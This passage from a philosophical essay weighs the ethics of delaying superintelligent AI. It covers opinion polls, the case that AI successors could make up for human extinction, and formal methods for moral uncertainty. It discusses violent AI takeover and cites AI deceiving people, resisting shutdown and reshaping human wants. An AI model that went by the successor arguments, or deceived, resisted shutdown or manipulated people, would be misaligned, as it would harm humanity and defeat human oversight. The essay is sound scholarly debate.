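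The answer about ten years is puzzling. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay would prevent an expected 360 million deaths, but about 620 million people would die in those ten years. Someone who believed that AI would have saved them all could still favour the delay if she thought killing was at least 1.7 times as bad as failing to save, or if she also cared about later generations. But Noetel's description of the question doesn't mention deaths from waiting, so most respondents probably weren't making this comparison.

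Other polls asked about development more broadly. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) first told Americans that superhuman AI means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It also said that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had likely voters choose between pairs of policies and say whether they agreed with several statements. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) included a question about extinction.

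| Survey | Sample | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Superhuman AI should never be developed, or only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 64%, including 30% who said never |
| Roy Morgan, October 2025 | 3,543 Australian adults | AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years | 25% |
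| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | Smarter-than-human AI should wait until its developers have shown that they can control it | 82% agreed, 8% disagreed |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same voters | Ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |

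Support for the ban was 63% or 21% depending on the alternative offered, so a politician could truthfully quote either figure. The 82% is impressive, but few people would say that companies should build something they can't control, and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. They might have answered differently if the question had mentioned a ten-year delay in a cure for cancer.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to. Among those who knew most about AI, 79% thought extinction was a good reason not to develop it, compared with 48% of those who knew least. The institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, takes this as a sign that knowledge makes people more careful. But its test of AI knowledge gave credit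 for knowing that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, so a high score partly measures awareness of the dangers. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first and the companies building it fourth.

It is unclear how many respondents in these polls had considered the risk before. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation post, when millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. All the surveys in the table predate the panic.

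Polls like these are good evidence against the claim that the public has already agreed to the gamble. They can't count as that agreement themselves, because respondents aren't deciding anything, and a thousand voters have no authority to accept a risk for everyone else. The United States and Australia together have less than 5% of the world's population. Most of the answers are also conditional. People would allow superhuman AI once someone had shown it to be safe, but only the Australian survey asked how safe it would have to be.

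A referendum would have more authority than a decision by a few people, but voters would need to know what risk they were accepting. A surgeon can tell a patient how many people in her condition died during the same operation. Nobody has such a record for superintelligence, so an honest estimate of the risk on the ballot would have to range from almost nothing to near certainty.

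## Would a flourishing AI civilisation make up for the end of humanity?

An AI that killed everyone would still be there afterwards and might fill the galaxy with happy minds of its own, whereas an asteroid would leave nothing like people behind. Most of the calculations so far have valued human extinction at zero, but on an impersonal view a flourishing AI civilisation could be worth a great deal. In the earlier example with a break-even risk of 90%, the present course was worth 1 and extinction 0. If the AIs that replaced us made extinction worth 1 as well, the break-even risk would reach 100%, so building AI would be no worse than holding off even if it were certain to kill everyone.

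### The case for AI successors

The usual case for slowing AI down follows Bostrom's 2003 argument that safety matters far more than speed because extinction would destroy the whole future. Some effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have) reply that an AI takeover would destroy only the human part of that future. Utilitarians who take the impersonal view count everyone's welfare equally, so they have no basic reason to prefer human descendants to AI ones. If they still want to wait, they must have some other reason, which defenders of this reply suspect is attachment to the human species.

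The argument assumes that the AIs would be conscious, or would at least have preferences that matter morally. Octopuses and people are probably both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Consciousness therefore seems to have evolved more than once, in very different nervous systems. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way.

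The other premise is that AIs with values of their own wouldn't produce a much worse world by utilitarian standards. They would learn from human writing, so they would probably pick up many human ideas about what matters. Even a strange goal could bring satisfaction to the mind pursuing it, as a luxury watch does to a collector. People aren't reliable utilitarians either, since many of the conscious beings they bring into existence are animals raised for food. Defenders say there are reasons on both sides, so we should suspend judgement about whether an AI future would be better than a human one.

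In online discussions of the argument, one critic objected that nobody has shown that AIs would have moral value at all. Defenders answered that AI lives could also turn out to be far better than ours, so the uncertainty cuts both ways. But for a utilitarian to be indifferent, the two possibilities would have to balance almost exactly. Let a be the average value of a future run by AIs, as a share of the value of one run by people. Bostrom's condition for accepting a delay of D years then becomes

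D < Δ · (1 − a) · L

where Δ is again the reduction in risk and L the length of the future. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years still holds if an AI future is worthless. If it is 99% as good as a human one, a delay of 100,000 years is worth accepting. But if a is above 1, any delay is a mistake and a takeover would be good news.

A background risk of 0.1% a year from other dangers already cuts the acceptable delay to about ten years. The delay falls to one year if a is 0.9, and to five weeks if a is 0.99. Nobody can estimate a that precisely, so this looks like a case of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness.

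Other critics said that our own values are the only standard we have for judging a future. Our children will share many of those values because they inherit our genes and culture, while AIs may share far fewer. Defenders replied that this standard sounds arbitrary if we replace "human values" with "North American values", and that everyone now alive will die and be replaced by new people anyway. The critics have a good reply to the second point, since parents would be appalled if the next generation cared about almost nothing they cared about. But someone who judges the future by its closeness to human values is no longer an impersonal utilitarian, as the argument set out to show.

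### Dying out and having died out

Extinction could be bad because of how it happens or because of what the world is like afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that a violent extinction would be terrible while it was happening. It would bring terror and pain and cut short eight billion lives, and the victims couldn't take comfort in knowing that others would rebuild.

People disagree much more about the aftermath. The philosopher Jan Narveson saw nothing wrong with extinction if everyone freely decided not to have children. Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone, and thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. David Benatar believes coming into existence always harms people,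 so he thinks a world without them would be better, though he condemns killing anyone to bring it about.

The possibility of AI successors makes it unclear what counts as human extinction. Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Greaves and MacAskill count any descendants of at least comparable moral status as human, whether or not they are biological. On either definition, AIs could kill every person on Earth without causing human extinction. Two people who say they want to prevent human extinction may therefore want very different things.

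Mogensen imagines a distant future with no human bodies but billions of minds that run on computers, descended from scans of human brains and still much like us. Many people wouldn't call that extinction. He thinks the right definition of extinction depends on why we care about survival. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as a valuable thing will want future people to resemble us in mind and body. Someone who cares about the values that govern the future could accept very alien descendants, provided they became alien for good reasons. According to *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the term, most people think of humanity as something more like a corporate body than the set of all living humans. An orchestra, for example, can outlast all its players, but it may or may not be the same orchestra if machines replace them all.

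### Excellence and conservation

Mogensen's survey also covers two kinds of reason, besides welfare, for wanting humanity to continue. Perfectionists hold that excellence in art, science, politics or sport is good in itself, whether or not it makes anyone happy. Achilles had to choose between excellence and happiness when he weighed a short, glorious life at Troy against a long, contented one at home.

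Perfectionism gives surprisingly weak support to human survival, because AIs might write better music and prove deeper theorems than humans. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that the first instance of an achievement is the most valuable, so humans would add little by repeating what AIs had already achieved. He also thinks it more plausible to average excellence than to add it up. On that view, human history might be better if it ended at its peak. Mogensen gives the example of the director Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*.

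A narrower version of perfectionism values the full development of capacities central to human nature, which makes humans harder for AIs to replace. But if people evolved into the feeble, dim-witted Eloi of H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, they would be developing their new nature perfectly well, and on this view there would be nothing to regret.

Conservatism, in the sense Mogensen discusses, is a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. Cohen (2011) defends this bias in *Rescuing conservatism*. Someone who loves a painting values that painting, and not only the amount of beauty it adds to the world, so she won't burn it to make room for a slightly more beautiful one. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) makes the related argument that we should sustain humanity because it is valuable in itself, which differs from trying to create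 as many happy lives as possible. Mogensen explains that this fits the common attitude that humanity should continue indefinitely but needn't be as large as possible at any given time.

In Mogensen's account of Frick's argument, humanity's value comes from its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. An AI with the same capacities would presumably be just as valuable. To object to replacing humanity with such an AI, Frick therefore needs something like Cohen's idea that one valuable thing can't simply replace another.

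The strength of the bias matters too. If existing things counted double, we should keep humanity unless the AI civilisation would be more than twice as good. But estimates of how many minds the future could hold differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, so anyone who adds up welfare without limit could easily conclude that it would be.

Cohen's bias towards existing valuable things also counts against undoing a replacement once it has happened. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) describes an example from the philosopher Jacob Nebel. Suppose something very slightly better has just replaced All Souls, the Oxford college where Cohen worked, and he could restore the old college by pressing a button. Cohen's bias favours keeping the replacement, because it is now the existing valuable thing, even though we would expect a conservative to press the button. In the same way, if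 AIs replaced humanity, the bias would count against recreating people from stored DNA in a way that harmed the AI civilisation.

Quigley avoids this by basing conservatism on attachment. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, and losing them is painful. He thinks some of this attachment is justified because a person who is always looking for something better, even a better spouse, will never be content. Attachment fades slowly after a loss, which explains the wish to restore the college. But after a violent takeover, nobody attached to humanity would be left, unless the AIs were attached to it.

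Mogensen also questions whether humanity deserves this kind of loyalty. Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it "would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended". People are also driving other species to extinction at rates comparable to those of past mass extinctions, and a consistent conservative should want to keep many of those species too. These are good reasons for people to behave better, but much weaker reasons to give the planet to successors whose behaviour nobody can predict.

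Mogensen also objects that, on the view that adding happy lives makes the world neither better nor worse, humanity's value in itself may not be enough to make survival better overall. Survival would also add a vast number of lives, which can leave the two futures impossible to rank. The extra value may not change that, just as an extra $100 didn't settle the choice between democracy and material security.

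A consequentialist can accept part of Cohen's view. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that many of his examples can be explained by treating historical significance as valuable in itself. Humanity has a long history that no newly built civilisation could copy, so a modeller could lower d to reflect its loss. Even so, according to the article, we may feel a stronger reason to preserve such things than to create them, and simply adding up value would not capture that difference.

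### What present lives need from later ones

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, starts with the concerns of people who are already alive. Suppose you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Few people would be indifferent just because they wouldn't be there to see it. Hardly anyone would add up the happiness and suffering the asteroid would prevent before deciding whether to be upset.

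Many present activities would also lose their point if humanity were about to end. Cancer researchers work willingly now, although they may well die before anyone finds a cure, because it could still help other people. If everyone else were going to die soon too, the researchers might not find a cure in time, and even an immediate cure would help people only briefly.

The asteroid would also kill the people you love, which alone could explain your dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. No one has to die early, but most people in the novel become apathetic and lose interest even in sex. Scheffler assumes that people in such a world would at least lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, and he calls this the afterlife conjecture. He points out that everyone now alive will die, yet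 no world leaders hold crisis meetings about it. If the end of births would be a catastrophe, then in some respects the birth of people we don't know matters more to us than our own survival.

Perhaps James's characters are only in shock, and people who had always known they were the last generation would cope better. Scheffler doubts this and thinks they would lack confidence from the start. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that the damage would spread as far as Scheffler thinks, since people value music and friendship for their own sake. Scheffler admits that this is speculation, and a novel isn't evidence of how real people would react.

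James's characters also expect nobody to come after them. Whether AI successors would help depends on the project. A physicist might be delighted to know that AIs would finish her theory, but a cancer researcher wouldn't care whether they found a cure after the last patient had died. Someone who keeps a language or a religion alive would want successors who spoke or believed it, rather than ones who only stored recordings of it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, records several speakers who expect AI to carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy into space. One suggestion is a time capsule of human knowledge and DNA. That would preserve something, but it wouldn't make people feel at home in the future. Scheffler thinks they want that too, so that dying is more "like a party one had to leave early".

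### A peaceful succession and a violent one

Two cases help separate these reasons. In the peaceful case, everyone freely decides not to have children, the people already alive enjoy long and happy lives, and conscious AIs inherit the Earth. In the violent case, AIs kill all eight billion people within a week. The AI civilisation that follows is equally good in both cases.

| Reason for concern | Is the peaceful succession bad? | Is the violent takeover bad? |
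|---|---|---|
| The welfare of people now alive | No | Yes |
| Constraints against killing | No | Yes |
| Total welfare, including that of AIs | Only if a human future would have been better | Yes, unless the AI future is better by enough to outweigh the deaths |
| Excellence | Only if it has to be human | Only if it has to be human |
| Humanity's value in itself | Yes | Yes |
| The bias towards existing things | Yes, unless the AIs are much better | Yes, unless the AIs are much better |
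| Projects that need later generations | Yes, for projects that AIs can't continue | Yes, and it also cuts short the work of people now alive |

Of these reasons, only humanity's value in itself counts against both cases unconditionally. The bias towards existing things counts against both unless the AIs are much better, and Scheffler's reason partly applies to both. None of these reasons implies that anyone should force people to have children, just as being sorry that a monastery is closing for lack of novices doesn't imply that anyone should be forced to join.

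The peaceful case also has to be truly voluntary. If people stopped having children because an AI had gradually changed what they wanted, as in Mitelut and colleagues' simulation, their agreement would count for much less. The youngest people would have had no part in the earlier decisions, and would grow old with almost nobody their own age.

Most people think the violent case is morally far worse, which is hard to explain by total welfare alone. If the AI civilisation supported Bostrom's 10³⁸ minds, eight billion deaths would reduce total welfare by only about one part in 10²⁸. To explain the difference, they need something like a constraint against killing.

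### Is it favouritism to prefer humanity?

Utilitarians from Jeremy Bentham to Peter Singer have held that a being's species is morally irrelevant, and that what matters is whether it can suffer or has preferences. By that standard, caring less about a pain because it occurs in a computer would be favouritism. But the reasons for human survival don't depend on such a bias. On Cohen's view, a flourishing AI civilisation that already existed would have the same claim to survive as humanity if people planned to replace it with a better one. Someone who would be content with Mogensen's scanned minds, who have no human bodies, can't be valuing the biological species for its own sake.

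Being unsure whether AIs are conscious isn't favouritism either, because each of us knows from experience that a human life can be worth living, and nobody yet has equally good evidence about an AI.

Some defenders of AI successors readily admit to favouring their family, their friends and other people now alive. But they find loyalty to the species itself puzzling, and compare it to a nationalist's willingness to sacrifice citizens for the nation. Suppose delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At 62 million deaths a year, about six billion people would die during the delay, while the lower risk would save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people alive today. Anyone who accepts that delay for the sake of the species treats living people as far less important than humanity's continuation.

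This is a strong objection to giving humanity's survival unlimited weight, but a less convincing one to giving it some weight, because Scheffler's argument connects caring about the species to caring about the people in it. If a teacher's life's work depends on there being later generations, caring about her includes caring whether those generations exist.

Defenders also propose a choice between two futures. In one, everyone enjoys another century in utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers horribly for two years and dies in pain, and a new group of human beings takes over. Most people would probably choose the first, but this shows only that some suffering is too great to accept for the sake of human survival. A fairer test would give everyone the same happy century in both futures and change only who comes next.

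If people still preferred human successors, nobody now alive would be worse off. At least on a person-affecting view, declining to create AIs would not wrong them either, because they would not yet exist. The charge of favouritism will become harder to answer if conscious AIs come to exist, because they will have interests of their own, which people may harm by putting humanity first.

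## How should one choose when moral theories disagree?

Someone might think it fairly likely that only outcomes matter, yet suspect that nobody may risk billions of people's lives without asking them. She could know every empirical fact about an AI launch and still not know whether it would be right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call this moral uncertainty. They compare options by choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a particular moral theory.

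Suppose she thinks a consequentialist view is 60% likely to be right and a constraint-based view 40% likely. Her options score as follows under each view.

| View | Probability | Launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 60% | 10 | 6 |
| Constraint-based | 40% | −20 | 0 |

Some philosophers, such as Elizabeth Harman, hold that a person should do what the true moral theory requires, whatever they believe. This gives little guidance to someone who doesn't know which theory is true.

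### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest rule is to follow the theory she finds most likely. Under this rule, she should launch, and she doesn't have to compare one theory's scores with another's.

But suppose she notices that her consequentialism comes in two versions, one that counts only existing people and one that also counts future people. She finds each 30% likely, and launching is right under both. The constraint-based view, at 40%, is now the one she finds most likely, so under the rule she should wait, even though she is still 60% confident that launching is right.

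The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman suggest that a person should treat two moral views as one theory if she is certain they will never disagree about any choice she faces. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of a person who gives utilitarianism a 2% probability and divides the other 98% equally among 98 slightly different versions of the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. These versions disagree in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories with a probability of 1% each. She must therefore follow utilitarianism, the most probable single theory, even when the other 98 all disagree with it.

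She could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible. Launching has a 60% chance of being permissible, however she divides consequentialism into versions. But this rule doesn't account for how much is at stake, so it would still have her launch even if launching scored −20 million on the constraint-based view.

Both rules also exclude good compromises. Suppose she could release only narrow systems for medical research, an option that scores 9 on the consequentialist view and −1 on the constraint-based view. This is close to the best option on both views, but neither view ranks it first, so she could not choose it under either rule.

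### Weighing theories by what is at stake

MacAskill and colleagues think she should usually maximise expected choiceworthiness. She multiplies each theory's score for an option by the theory's probability, then adds up the results:

Launch: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Wait: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6

She should therefore wait, even though she thinks launching is probably right. If the narrow medical systems are available, she should choose them instead, because they score 5.

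The main argument for this method is that people already consider the stakes when they are unsure of the facts. A driver slows down at a blind corner, even if there is probably nobody around it, because arriving slightly late matters much less than injuring someone. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be arbitrary to treat moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about biology or the weather.

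A believer in constraints might object that this brings back expected-value reasoning, and in one sense it does. If the consequentialist score for launching rose from 10 to 20, launching would beat waiting by 4 to 3.6, so a good enough utopia could outweigh the prohibition. This is possible only because the person choosing thinks the prohibition may not exist. If she were certain of it, the consequentialist scores would have no weight and no utopia could change the answer.

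### How big is −20?

If the constraint-based view's scale is shrunk to a fifth, so that launching scores −4 and waiting still scores 0, launching has an expected choiceworthiness of 4.4, against 3.6 for waiting, and she should launch. The answer changes once the scale falls below 30% of its original size, even though each theory still ranks the options as before and her confidence in each is unchanged.

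Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method does not fix the unit of each theory's scale. This does not matter within a single theory, but when we compare two theories, the choice of units determines how much a difference in value on one scale counts against a difference on the other. The theories themselves may contain no information about how to choose those units.

MacAskill and colleagues show how much can depend on the exchange rate between moral theories. Someone who used to think killing was much worse than letting die could give up the distinction by deciding either that letting die is as bad as she thought killing was, or that killing is only as bad as she thought letting die was.

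Suppose another year of safety work would lower the risk of a fatal launch by half a percentage point. Waiting would prevent an expected 40 million killings, but 62 million people whom a successful launch might have saved would die during that year. If killing is ten times as bad as letting die, and letting one person die counts as one unit of badness, waiting is better by 338 million units. If killing and letting die are equally bad, launching is better, but the margin depends on how bad each death is. It is 22 million units if each death counts as one unit, and 220 million if each counts as ten. Someone who is 80% sure that the two are equally bad should therefore wait if each death would then count as one unit, and launch if it would count as ten.

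MacAskill and colleagues reply that these are two different moral theories, so she should divide her confidence between them as she would with any moral question. That makes the comparison meaningful but requires another probability that is very hard to estimate.

If two theories can't be compared, someone choosing between them might try to give them equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best option as equally good, and each theory's worst option as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that divide all acts into right and wrong. If the rule covered every possible choice, one lie could count as heavily on such a theory as ten billion lives of agony on a utilitarian one. They prefer to give every theory's scores the same variance, a measure of how far the scores spread around their average.

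When there are only two options, both methods make the gap between the options the same size on every theory. As Mogensen points out, this means that no theory can have more at stake than another. Launching therefore wins by 0.6 to 0.4, the same result as following the most likely theory. She could avoid this by equalising the theories over all possible choices, but she would then need a list of every choice that counts.

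A good compromise can make the exchange rate matter much less. The narrow medical systems have the highest expected choiceworthiness as long as the constraint-based view's scale is between about 8% and 450% of its original size.

### When one theory swamps the others

If launching had a value of minus infinity under the constraint-based view, even a 1% chance that the view is right would be enough to rule out a launch. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism but gives 1% to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so to maximize expected value he must let the ten people die. But he should also give some probability to a theory on which letting them die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have infinite expected losses, and the calculation can't rank them.

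Their main reply is that infinite stakes cause the same trouble when we are uncertain only about facts, so a solution to one version of the problem would probably solve the other. This is true but not very reassuring, since they admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution.

They also suggest that an absolute prohibition may only rank options, without making some infinitely bad. Each theory could then give an option one point for every alternative it ranks lower. In a choice between launching and waiting, the constraint-based view would give waiting one point, and that view's 40% probability would limit its influence.

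One theory can vastly outweigh another even without infinite scores. Adding a happy person to the world raises total welfare by the same amount however many people already exist, but changes average welfare less and less as the population grows. Mogensen reports a result by Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord that, in a large enough population, the stakes are far higher on views that add up welfare than on the average view. Even someone who finds the average view much more plausible would then follow the views that add up welfare. The result assumes that the exchange rate between the theories stays fixed as the population grows, and equalising the theories afresh for each choice would prevent it.

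### Settling the case in a parliament

Bostrom (2009) suggested another approach, using the metaphor of a parliament to which moral theories send delegates. He has since said that the person-affecting view in his model of longer lives might be one of the views represented there. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes how such a parliament could work. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, so our example has 60 consequentialists and 40 defenders of constraints. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that the winner will be chosen by a lottery in which each option's chance equals its share of the votes.

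If launching and waiting are the only options, the delegates expect a 60% chance of a launch. That prospect is worth 8.4 to the consequentialists (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6) and −12 to the defenders of constraints. Both groups prefer the narrow medical systems, which are worth 9 to the consequentialists and −1 to the defenders, so everyone should vote for them. If the consequentialists valued those systems at only 8, they would refuse unless the defenders offered something more, such as their votes on another issue.

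Newberry and Ord then select the option with the most votes. The delegates mistakenly expect a lottery, which gives the majority a reason to bargain, and deceiving them does no harm because they are imaginary. But if there is no compromise and nothing to trade, the 60 consequentialists outvote the others and the parliament votes to launch.

Shrinking the constraint-based view's scale to a fifth changes nothing here, because each group compares only its own prospects. The parliament also reaches some compromises that maximizing expected choiceworthiness would usually not select. For example, both groups prefer an option worth 8.5 and −9 to the lottery, but that option has the highest expected choiceworthiness only if the constraint-based view's scale is between about 20% and 42% of its original size.

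Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the debate with a formula from economics, the Nash bargaining solution. It measures how much each theory gains over what would happen without an agreement, raises each gain to the power of that theory's probability, and multiplies the results. The option with the largest product wins. Suppose that without an agreement each theory would get its own worst result, 6 for the consequentialist view and −20 for the other. A lottery with a probability λ of launching then has the product

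(4λ)^0.6 × (20(1 − λ))^0.4

This is largest when λ is 0.6, whatever positive numbers replace 4 and 20. She should therefore launch with a probability of 60%, though a lottery is an odd way to decide the future of humanity. If the narrow medical systems are available, the formula implies that she should choose them without a lottery.

The result of the bargaining depends on what would happen without an agreement, and imagining delegates doesn't settle that. If the default were to wait, delegates for the constraint-based view could only lose by agreeing to anything else, and they could block a launch even if their view had a probability of 1%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of expected choiceworthiness.

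*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) instead gives each theory a share of the person's resources. This suits a donor, who can split her money 60:40 between two causes, but not someone deciding whether to launch a superintelligence, because that choice can't be divided.

The majority preferences of a parliament can also form a cycle. Suppose three theories are equally likely. The first ranks a launch first, then a pause, then a permanent ban. The second ranks the pause first, then the ban, then the launch. The third ranks the ban first, then the launch, then the pause, because people would die waiting and the survivors would still face the gamble. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer the launch to the pause, the pause to the ban, and the ban to the launch. If they vote on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the result. Newberry and Ord regard this as a serious defect,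 but think almost any method that stops unlikely theories from dominating will have it.

### Keeping the choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open, and it depends partly on what people might learn in the meantime. Someone who waits to launch an advanced AI system can usually still launch it later, while extinction or a permanent loss of control ends the choice for good.

MacAskill and colleagues calculate the value of moral information by comparing the expected result of deciding with it and without it. In the smaller-scale version of the case, launching immediately scores 4.4. If the decision-maker could first find out which theory was right, there is a 60% chance she would launch and score 10, and a 40% chance she would wait and score 0. Her expected score would be 6, so the information is worth the difference of 1.6. It is worth 1.2 if her inquiry has a 90% chance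 of identifying the right theory, 0.4 if the chance is 70%, and nothing if it is 60%, because neither answer would then change her plan.

The delay is worthwhile only if the value of the information outweighs the loss from waiting. In a few years she would probably learn more about AI than about ethics, but she can use the same method to value better evidence about the risk.

People with different moral theories can support the same initial delay. If the risk starts at 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months under Bostrom's person-affecting model and 29 years under Binder's rule with a 0.1% background risk. Someone who cares about consent or self-government could use the time for public debate, so they can all agree to wait the first eight months. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, they no longer agree, because the best choice is to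 launch immediately under Bostrom's model and to wait about 79 years under Binder's rule.

Waiting for AI carries moral risk, even if no theory seems to forbid it. Someone who thinks letting people die is as bad as killing them may regard an avoidable year's delay as comparable to 62 million killings. MacAskill and colleagues make a similar point about vegetarianism. They criticise the argument that eating meat might be a grave wrong while eating vegetables can't be, pointing out that some views favour buying meat from animals with good lives because the demand brings more such animals into existence.

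A pause might also become permanent. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year. In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person lives another 700 years if AI is launched now, about 875 if it is launched after a five-year pause, and 40 if the pause never ends. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of its becoming permanent is below about 21%. Someone with a constraint-based view might not mind a permanent ban, but on an impersonal view it could be almost as bad as extinction if humanity needed advanced AI to achieve most of its potential.

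But later generations can repeal a ban, and they can't reverse extinction. If a ban had a 2% chance of repeal each year, it would last 50 years on average. That is short for humanity but longer than the 40 years the average person has left, and for people who die before the repeal, the delay is as irreversible as a failed launch.

Waiting keeps the choice open only if other developers wait too. If a rival launches during the pause, the country that paused loses its chance to decide and may face a more dangerous launch than its own would have been.
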